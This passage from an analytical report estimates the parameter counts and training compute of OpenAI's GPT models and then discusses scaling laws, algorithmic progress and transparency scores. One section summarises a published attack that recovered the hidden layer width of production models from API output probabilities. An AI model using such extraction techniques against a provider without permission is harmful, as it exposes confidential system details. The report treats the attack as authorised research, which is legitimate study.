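Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below each estimate. The line gives estimates of 106 billion parameters for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 16 billion for gpt-oss-20b, although both were presumably among the 93 models used to fit it.

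### From scores to sizes

Solving the equation for *N* turns a closed model's score into a size:

*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242)/0.159)

GPT-5 answered 75.8% correctly. The exponent is 0.516/0.159 ≈ 3.245, so *N* is about 1,760 billion, or 1.8 trillion parameters. The table applies the formula to the scores that OpenAI's main models got without extra thinking time.

| Model | Correct | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
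|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 250 billion | 77 billion to 790 billion |
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 620 billion | 190 billion to 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 330 billion to 3.3 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 670 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 1.8 trillion | 550 billion to 5.6 trillion |
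| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 630 billion | 200 billion to 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.0% | 570 billion | 180 billion to 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 330 billion to 3.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 330 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion |

Reasoning barely affects these figures. GPT-5 scored only 0.7 points higher when it could think first, and across 30 pairs of models the average gain was 2.3 points. Thinking may help a model retrieve a fact, but only if the model has stored it.

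Some of the estimates look odd. GPT-4 Turbo is estimated to be larger than GPT-4, even though it was cheaper and faster. Longer training or more recent text could have improved its recall without any extra parameters. The estimates for the point releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 are well below the one for GPT-5, and then the estimate rises sharply for GPT-5.5.

Li compared the models' wrong answers for signs that they had been trained separately. Two versions of the same network often invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while independently trained networks almost never do. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same answer 56% of the time. Successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 did so less than 10% of the time. That suggests OpenAI retrained the model between releases, so its size could really have changed. But these comparisons rest on only 11 to 48 questions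 each, and a retrained model can also be the same size as before.

### Refusals and the choice of scoring rule

One extra percentage point on the score raises a model's estimated size by about 16%, and ten points raise it more than fourfold. A model that declines to answer gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly, so the method underestimates the size of models that often decline.

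Caution may explain much of the pattern in the GPT-5 series. In the sixth tier, GPT-5 got 44% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined roughly 30%. GPT-5.1 declined nearly 60%, while GPT-5.5 declined only about 2%, with 67% right and 31% wrong. On the questions they attempted, GPT-5 was right about 63% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 68%. GPT-5 probably declined the questions it was least sure of, so it would have done worse on those. Still, part of the apparent growth from 1.8 to 4.7 trillion parameters must come from GPT-5.5's greater willingness to guess.

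GPT-4.1 also guessed at nearly everything, which may be why it appears larger than GPT-5. Under one of Li's alternative scoring rules, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, GPT-4.1's estimate falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters.

The scoring rule caused a larger problem in the first version of the study, which Li published in April 2026. Li estimated there that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely on Twitter. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Two LessWrong users, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This helped small models most, because they guess more, and so made the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model.

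Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems gave an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They presented this as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li replied that the study had taken about four days with AI agents and that it "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models.

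The revised paper, the source of the figures in the table, drops the penalty for wrong answers. No tier score can then be negative, so the rule about zeros no longer matters. This is an improvement, but the estimates for GPT-5.5 in the paper's comparison of scoring rules still range from about 1 to 4.9 trillion parameters. The rules that give the lowest estimates fit the open models much worse, so they deserve less weight.

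Estimates above a trillion parameters also rest on little data. The only open models that large were DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and versions of Kimi K2, at about 1 trillion. From Li's line, the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 181 billion parameters without thinking and 2.2 trillion with thinking.

### Continuing famous texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) measured how well models recall famous texts rather than obscure facts. Almost every large training dataset includes *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, usually many times. A larger model can memorise more of their exact wording, so it should be better at predicting the word that follows a fragment.

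The test uses 37 such texts and fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. For each text and length, the model gets 100 random fragments and must name the next word. Nikolić tried five prompts for each fragment and counted the answer as correct if any of them produced the right word. He also tested the models on four obscure texts and subtracted their accuracy on these, to separate memorisation from a general ability to guess the next word. He kept both the original accuracies and the differences, which gives 2 × 6 × 37 = 444 numbers per model.

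Principal component analysis then reduces the 444 numbers to a single index, *z*, the weighted sum that varies most between models. Nothing in this step refers to size. On 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, however, the index followed size closely (R² = 0.95):

*N* = 41.2 × e^(0.62*z*)

An index of 2, for example, corresponds to about 142 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. All 19 models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

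For closed models, Nikolić reports only lower bounds. He uses either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest of the 19 open models that the closed model beats by a statistically significant margin, whichever is larger. The curve's estimate for GPT-4o is 139 billion parameters, half of which is about 69 billion. But GPT-4o also clearly beat Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, so its bound is 111 billion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound, while the bound is 217 billion for GPT-5.3's chat version and 9 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

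Nikolić reads the matching bounds as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models, and perhaps kept to a strict limit. The evidence for this is weak. The three models share a bound because they all beat Command A and none clearly beat the next larger reference model, which has 124 billion parameters. A lower bound also cannot establish an upper limit, since GPT-5.4 could have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4o and still have the same lower bound.

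### Why the two methods can both be right

Nikolić's bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 is about a tenth of Li's estimate of 1.1 trillion. The difference could come from a mixture-of-experts design. When Nikolić tested his method on 16 open models of this kind, his bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total. Four of the models got the same bound as GPT-5.4, and their true sizes were 397 billion, 400 billion, 424 billion and 1 trillion.

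The two methods are therefore compatible for GPT-4o, where the bound is 28% of Li's central estimate, and just about compatible for GPT-5.4, where it is 10%. They are harder to reconcile for GPT-4.1, where the bound is only 5% of Li's 2.2 trillion, a smaller share than for any of the open models. Li's figure is probably too high, given how freely that model guesses.

Li found that total parameters predict recall in mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters, accounting for 67% of the variation in scores against 41%. This suggests that facts are stored throughout the network, including in experts that a given token does not use. Sturb and LawrenceC pointed out that the active counts of the open models lie in a narrow range, which by itself weakens the correlation. In the first version's data, the typical error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total ones.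 If Li is right, his estimates are of total size, while the 6*ND* rule needs the active count.

Refusals and post-training can also make a model look smaller than it is in Nikolić's results, as they can in Li's. The model may refuse to continue a literary text, or it may have lost some general knowledge in specialised training. Its developer might also have trained it not to reproduce books, for copyright reasons. A lower bound on its size would still be valid in these cases, but less informative.

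Differences in training data are a more serious problem, because they can make an estimate too high or too low. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but it answers so many questions about obscure facts correctly that Li's line gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion. If GPT-5.5 had an equally large advantage from its training data, its true size would be below a trillion.

Nikolić tried to check whether the famous texts appeared about equally often in the models' training data. He ranked the texts by how well each of 56 models continued them, then compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts. But this agreement shows only that the same texts are easy for different models to continue. If one company had trained on every text three times as often as another, its model could do better on all 37 without any change in their order. The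 contrast with the obscure texts is also weak evidence, because a ranking of four items can change a lot by chance.

### The width of the last layer

Output probabilities can reveal part of a model's structure directly. In its last step, a GPT model turns a list of *h* internal numbers, where *h* is the width of the layer, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but a model's list of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, however long it is. If *h* were 2, for example, every list would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. The rank of a table of such lists, which is the number of independent lists in it, therefore cannot exceed *h*, and with enough varied lists it normally equals *h*.

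Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to find the widths of two small, older OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Those widths match models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. For five of six open models of known width, the result was within one of the true value. The exception was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

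Carlini and colleagues also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $200, although their abstract gives numbers only for ada and babbage. In a dense model, width is a strong clue to size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096, and the 65-billion version has a width of 8,192. Outsiders could therefore estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's size if it was dense, but if it was a mixture of experts, they could not tell from the width how many experts it had.

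OpenAI had approved the work and helped confirm the results. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs to make the technique harder or more expensive to use. These restrictions do not block Li's and Nikolić's methods, which need only ordinary text answers.

### All the estimates together

The table compares estimates of the models' total parameters. The figures in the second column come from the leaked account of GPT-4 and from Erdil's calculation based on GPT-4o's price and speed.

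| Model | Leak, or price and speed | Li, 90% interval | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 77 billion to 790 billion | 9 billion |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 190 billion to 2.0 trillion | – |
| GPT-4o | 100 billion to 400 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 670 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.5 | Training compute only | – | – |
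| GPT-5 | Training compute only | 550 billion to 5.6 trillion | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 330 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Number of chips only | – | – |

The estimates agree best for GPT-4o. Any size between about 120 and 400 billion parameters fits all three methods, which use quite different evidence. Li's interval is so wide that some overlap was likely anyway, but Li and Erdil also agree that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4. The leaked figure for GPT-4 only just falls within Li's interval and is nearly three times his central estimate.

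The methods agree on GPT-3.5 Turbo only if it is a mixture of experts. Nikolić's curve gives an estimate of 17 billion parameters before he halves it. If the model were dense and this estimate had the same twofold margin of error as those for the open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have at most 34 billion parameters, less than half the lower bound of Li's interval.

Li's figure is the only estimate of GPT-5's parameter count, but it is at least compatible with the estimates of the model's training compute. If GPT-5 has 1.8 trillion parameters and uses about 16% of them for each token, as GPT-4 does according to the leak, then about 280 billion are active. At that size, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train it on about 30 trillion tokens, a believable amount. Li's estimate is also the only one for GPT-5.5, and neither method has produced one for GPT-6 Astra.

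## How much of the gain can be credited to scale

Reasoning scores and training compute both rose over most of the GPT series, but OpenAI also changed its data, its training methods and how long its models run before answering. Researchers try to separate these influences with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its scale. These formulas predict loss very well but reasoning much less well. Outsiders also have to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models themselves.

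### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is a well-known success for scaling laws. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted the loss without using any results from that run, by extending the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c* from much smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks *aC*ᵇ, the part of the loss that compute can remove, by the same proportion. If *b* were −0.1, for example, that reduction would be about 21%.

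Outsiders cannot use this curve to work out GPT-4's compute, because OpenAI published it on a relative axis. Let *C*₄ be GPT-4's true compute and *x* the position on the axis, so that *C* = *C*₄*x* and GPT-4 is at *x* = 1. Then

*L* = *a*(*C*₄*x*)ᵇ + *c* = (*aC*₄ᵇ)*x*ᵇ + *c*

The values of *b* and *c* stay the same, and *C*₄ appears only in the constant *aC*₄ᵇ. A reader can estimate that constant from the chart but cannot separate *a* from *C*₄, because the chart would look the same whether GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true compute of one of the small models would set the scale of the axis, but OpenAI did not publish that either.

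OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It fitted a similar curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four other groups were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

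This forecast went further than a forecast of loss because it predicted a skill, but it covered favourable cases. The method works only for problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. It cannot predict performance on problems that small models never solve, where a forecast would be most useful.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

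Later work suggests that such forecasts have a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark it examined, compute was useful for predicting pass rates only when the largest model used to make the forecast had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. OpenAI extrapolated ten times further, but it could choose its problems and use the same training methods at every size.

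### Why loss is a poor guide to reasoning scores

Loss is an average over all tokens, whereas most reasoning tests score only the final answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The model then solves the problem with probability *q*¹⁰, which is 11% when *q* is 80%, 60% when it is 95% and 90% when it is 99%. A steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden ability to solve whole problems.

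The same arithmetic magnifies forecasting errors. If someone predicts 90% accuracy per step, give or take 3 points, the predicted final score on a ten-step problem ranges from 25% to 48%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Reasoning models do correct some of their mistakes, so their final score also depends on how well they do that.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when a question takes only one step. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why in five families of open models. As compute grows, a model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability. But the model is marked correct only if that probability is higher than the probability of every wrong option, and the probabilities of the wrong options also change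 with compute. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 5% and that of a wrong option from 1% to 6%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

The researchers measured how strongly the models' results on each question correlated with compute. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used only the probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability relative to the listed options, and it fell again when they marked answers as right or wrong. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to GPT-4, but at any size a model's multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options.

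Developers can partly work around this by forecasting in two stages. For Llama 3, Meta first predicted the probability of the correct answer from training compute, then used an S-shaped curve to convert it into accuracy, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). The second stage is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, after a suitable transformation, task performance changes nearly linearly with loss in the best cases, but not in all.

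### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Several of its examples come from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in a range of sizes. Accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and sums with four or five digits required the largest model. The paper also counts chain-of-thought prompting as emergent, because it helped Google's LaMDA with mathematical word problems only from about 10²³ FLOP.

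*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from the choice of metric. If a sum counts as wrong whenever one digit is wrong, steady progress on single digits produces a sudden jump, as in the ten-step problem. Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this view on six tasks, where loss improved at model sizes at which accuracy was still flat. They considered the explanation incomplete, though, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

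Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, and still found that scores began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

Chance in training may account for some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition from different random starting points. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had practised on and one that mostly could not. The chance of a model succeeding rose gradually with size, but testing only one model per size could show a sudden jump.

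They found the same split on MMLU when they retrained a small Qwen model 80 times, randomly resetting its last layers each time. Some runs scored about 0% and others 25% or more, while a model three times the size consistently scored at about chance level or better. The runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so this result is only indirect evidence about reasoning.

All sides agree that larger models tend to do better, so the dispute gives no reason to doubt that scale contributed to GPT-4's gain. But it does affect how much anyone can infer from a single model at each size, which is all OpenAI releases for most generations.

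### Dividing GPT-4's gain between compute and methods

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose about 70-fold if the leaked figures are right. Effective compute, which also counts the gain from better methods, rose further. If efficiency tripled every year, the 34 months between the two releases add a factor of 3^(34/12) ≈ 22, or roughly 20. Effective compute then rose about 70 × 20 = 1,400-fold. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

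share from methods = log 20 / log 1,400 ≈ 41%

The factor for methods depends on the dates chosen. Counting only up to August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, would reduce it from about 22 to 12.

An error in the compute estimate also changes the shares. Suppose test scores had established the 1,400-fold total, so that methods must account for whatever compute does not. The table shows how the shares change if the 70-fold compute estimate is three times too high or too low.

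| True growth in compute | Growth left for methods | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|
| 23-fold | 60-fold | 57% |
| 70-fold | 20-fold | 41% |
| 210-fold | 7-fold | 26% |

Methods could thus account for a quarter of the gain or more than half of it, even though the test scores are the same. An error this large is quite possible, because most of the figures for GPT-4 trace back to one article.

The assumed rate of efficiency progress matters at least as much. With 70-fold growth in compute, methods would account for 32% of the gain if efficiency doubled each year and 61% if it rose tenfold each year.

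### Estimates of progress in methods

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Most later estimates of the rate are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects many of them and gives a wider interval for the 2024 result, based on updated data.

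| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60× | Median across capability levels: 16× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute needed to reach a capability level that another model may already have reached. A developer can catch up quickly by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), but this does not in itself improve the best models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× a year, but from the falling price of running open models, so its agreement only weakly confirms the 2024 figure.

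The statistics are also fragile. The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who worked on one of the other estimates, argued that this assumption could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute post-training takes.

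"Methods" also covers better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. An efficiency gain of 10× a year would amount to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not very different.

A more basic problem is that a method's benefit can depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10×, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another 10×. Measured in logarithms, 88% of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, and the "Chinchilla" rule, which calls for more training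 text relative to a model's size.

GPT-3 was already a transformer, so only the Chinchilla rule could have helped GPT-4 overtake it. The rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7, while the leaked figures for GPT-4 give 46 per active parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the benefit at 3.7× for 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, that would be over 40% of the assumed 20-fold gain from methods. The benefit would have been smaller in a smaller model, so crediting it entirely to methods or entirely to scale would be arbitrary.

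Their own experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extended the results to around 10²³. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that carefully tuned models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws, but warns that extrapolating from them requires care. The exact multiples are therefore uncertain. The objection to a clean split still stands, because most estimates assume that gains do not depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption and says that it lacked the data to test it.

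### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5's gain is the hardest to credit to scale. It scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet it probably took less compute to train. The highest estimate of GPT-5's training compute is only 1.2 times the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also gained 12 points over GPT-4, but that took at least three times the compute and two years of better methods. Unless GPT-5's base model was much larger than Epoch AI assumes, something other than training compute produced most of its lead over GPT-4.5.

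Epoch AI attributes the lead to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer using these techniques could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train without them.

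According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the techniques to GPT-4.5 on the same scale because doing so would have taken more experiments, more high-quality training problems and more time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that influenced the decision. These reasons are plausible, but they are inferences from outside the company.

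The tenfold saving is also uncertain. It matches the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which fitted a curve relating the scores of GPT models to their pre-training compute. It used the curve to find how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, o1 matched a hypothetical GPT-4o with about nine times the pre-training compute. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude models gave multiples between 1 and 100. In those models, about half of the benefit came from reasoning training and the rest from longer thinking.

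The calculation requires compute figures that OpenAI withholds. It also assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch AI has estimated from test scores.

GPT-5's success does not show that larger pre-training runs had stopped helping. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and probably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's compute. If it had 23 times, the top of the range from hardware estimates, the trend would predict higher scores and GPT-4.5 might fall short. Better post-training could also have raised its scores, as a reader commented under the post.

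Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run fits that forecast. It also makes Astra's gain over GPT-5 harder to explain, since compute probably increased and methods probably improved.

### Two reasoning models of known size

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open reasoning models whose sizes it published. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, with 5.1 billion active, and 20.9 billion for the smaller one, with 3.6 billion active. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours, and training the smaller one took a little over a tenth of that.

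These hours set a firm upper limit on compute. At the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, the larger model used at most

2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a third of GPT-4's leaked total. The limit would double with 8-bit arithmetic and still be below GPT-4's figure. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on MMLU at high reasoning effort, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. The conditions were not equal, since GPT-4's base model did not have a reasoning model's long chain of thought.

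At 40% utilisation, the training hours of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, correspond to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3's published figure. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, and gpt-oss-20b scored 80% to 85%, depending on reasoning effort. More training compute cannot explain that gain. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. Compounded over the 63 months between the releases, that rate means GPT-3's methods would have needed 38 to 4,700 times the compute to match gpt-oss-20b.

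Comparing the two gpt-oss models shows where scale still helped. OpenAI tested both at three levels of reasoning effort. The models took AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, without tools.

| Test | Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
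| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | gpt-oss-120b | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| MMLU | gpt-oss-20b | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

In mathematics, longer thinking almost made up for the smaller size. The gap shrank from 13 points at low effort to less than one at high effort, and the smaller model at high effort easily beat the larger one at medium. The limited room for a gap at high scores does not fully explain this, because the larger model's odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times the smaller one's at low effort and 1.1 times at high effort. The competition had only 30 problems, so these figures are imprecise.

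On GPQA Diamond, the larger model still led by almost 9 points at high effort. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker results on such tests to its size, because the tests require more knowledge. This agrees with Li's finding that newer models need fewer parameters to store reasoning skills, but not to store obscure facts. Scale may therefore account for more of the gain on exams that mix knowledge with reasoning than on purely mathematical ones.

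Even these disclosures don't show which part of scale helped. The larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and its training took almost ten times as long. The extra time could mean that it processed about seven times as many tokens, by the 6*ND* rule, but it could also reflect less efficient use of the chips or more reinforcement learning. OpenAI says only that the models trained on "trillions of tokens".

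OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that both models were trained with techniques informed by o3 and other advanced internal models. As with GPT-5, a larger model may have written some of the training data, and the compute totals for the gpt-oss models would not include the compute used by that larger model.

### Forecasts with and without scale figures

Predicting what a given amount of compute will achieve requires knowing how much existing models used. Suppose a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP wants to match GPT-6 Astra. In the scenarios based on Astra's chip count, it used 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so methods would have to become 26 to 350 times as efficient. That would take 3.0 to 5.3 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 1.4 to 2.5 years if it improves 10× a year. Knowing Astra's compute would narrow these ranges, but the rate of progress would still be uncertain.

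Outsiders can forecast capability by extending its trend over time as easily as OpenAI can, because this requires no figures for scale. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index can both be used this way. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

Such a trend line can become inaccurate without warning when the causes of the trend change. Extending the older pace from April 2024 would have underestimated scores two years later by about 14 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the estimated turning point came five months before OpenAI released o1, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

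Extending the line also assumes that compute, data and methods will keep improving together. If compute stopped growing, an index rising by 15 points a year would slow to 7.5 points a year if compute had supplied half of the growth, or to 12 if it had supplied a fifth. Both cases fit the same past scores, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without better figures for the compute behind those scores.

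## What undisclosed scale means for safety assessment and regulation

Figures for the scale of OpenAI's models would help outsiders explain the company's progress, and safety researchers could use them to prepare for the next model. They also matter for regulation, because lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written compute thresholds into their rules. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that publishing such figures would cause problems. European law now requires the company to record them but does not require it to publish them.

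### OpenAI's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators in three groups, covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreements, and the companies can then contest the result. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of how well they behave.

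| Edition | OpenAI model | OpenAI's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 48 | 37 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | 49 | 58 |
| December 2025 | o3 | 35 | 41 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave OpenAI 48 out of 100 points for GPT-4, which put it third of ten companies, according to Fortune (2023). GPT-4 got 20 of the 33 points for the model itself and 21 of the 35 for distribution and use, leaving 7 of the 32 for resources. It got none for model size, components or architecture.

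Six months later, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average score rose by 21 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that six companies released new information about their training compute. OpenAI's score rose by one point, and its results on compute and data did not change.

In the 2025 edition, o3 scored zero on all nine compute indicators, all five on the properties of the training data and all four on basic information about the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's own entries for training compute, hardware, length of the run, data size and cost as "Not disclosed". OpenAI earned a point on one of the 34 indicators on resources, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

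A company can earn the index's point for compute by reporting the total to only one significant figure, such as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and noting how it measured it. Rounding this way changes the total by a factor of 1.5 at most, whereas the scenarios for GPT-6 Astra based on its chip count differ by a factor of 13.5.

The fall from 49 to 35 points overstates how much OpenAI's openness declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones, many of them stricter. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4 earned one point for its disclosed types of input and another for its types of output. The 2025 edition combined both with size, components and architecture in a single indicator that required companies to disclose all five. OpenAI's documentation gave o3's input and output types but not its size or architecture,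 so OpenAI earned no point. The flagship model had also changed, and so had the set of companies included in the average.

Some of the decline was real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and left the same question unanswered in 2025.

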